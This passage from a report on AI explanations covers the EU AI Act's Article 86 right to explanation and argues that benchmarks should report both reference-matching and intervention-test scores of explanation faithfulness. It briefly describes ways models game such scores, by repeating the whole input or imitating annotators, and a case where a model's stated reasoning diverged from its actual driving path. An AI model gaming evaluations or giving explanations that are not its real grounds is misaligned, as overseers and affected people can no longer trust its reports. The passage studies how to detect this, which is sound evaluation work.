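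The EU's AI Act adds a right with looser wording. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

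A company would find it hard to argue that a sensible list of grounds is enough under Article 86, because an explanation of the system's role is false if the system played a different role. This is so even though the article does not contain the words "actually applied" or mention what would have changed the result. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, which they cannot do if the stated grounds are not the real ones.

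Article 86 was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. An amendment has since postponed the main obligations for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as applying to chapter III of the act. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so the delay does not obviously cover it.

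### The case for reporting both kinds of score

A benchmark that serves more than one of these overseers needs more than one score. The two main kinds have different practical strengths:

| | Reference-matching score | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | References are expensive to write well, but scoring is then cheap | No references needed, but several runs for every case |
| Access | Only the explanation and the reference | The ability to rerun the model, and for some tests its parameters |
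| Easy way to game it | Imitate the references | Repeat the whole input, or train on the known hints |

The costs of references and tests are closer than they first appear. Good medical references need a clinician's time, while Hase and Potts report that a small training run with its tests cost about $6.25 and took two and a half hours. Repeated runs raise the total. Mayne and colleagues needed 70,000 predictions for each model they evaluated, since five observers each judged 7,000 pairs twice. But a benchmark can test a random sample instead of every item, and 400 cases are enough to estimate a pass rate of about 80% to within four percentage points.

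A stronger argument for reference scoring is that it doesn't require access to the model. A hospital that buys a closed system can compare its explanations with expert references even if the vendor allows no experiments, and a researcher can score explanations from a model that no longer exists. Intervention tests require access to the version of the model that produced the explanation and control over its input. The customer in the Austrian case had neither. A regulator could demand both, and under the arrangement for trade secrets, an authority may already see information that the customer cannot.

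Developers can game either score, but the methods differ, so reporting both makes this harder. A model that repeats the whole input can pass the word-insertion test but will match a concise reference poorly. A model that imitates annotators will match the references but fail when a tester removes the evidence it cites. With Alpamayo-R1, a benchmark that scored only agreement with the references would have missed the growing mismatch between text and path. A developer can still train for both scores at once. Reporting both works best if the testers keep their hints and edits private and change them regularly.

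Adding an intervention test to a benchmark may give false precision, because these tests disagree with one another. The planted-mechanism experiments justify this concern. A benchmark can reduce the problem by naming the exact test instead of calling the result "faithfulness", and by publishing a control, such as a paraphrase or a rerun of the unedited question.

The two scores are most useful when they cover the same cases. If 90% of a model's explanations match the references and 80% pass an intervention test, the averages show only that between 70% and 80% do both. With results for each case, a developer could also see what to repair. An explanation that matches the reference but fails the test may be sound advice, but the developer can't rely on it to understand the model. If an explanation passes the test but contradicts a good reference, it probably gives a bad reason that the model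 does use, and the developer should fix the model rather than the explanation.
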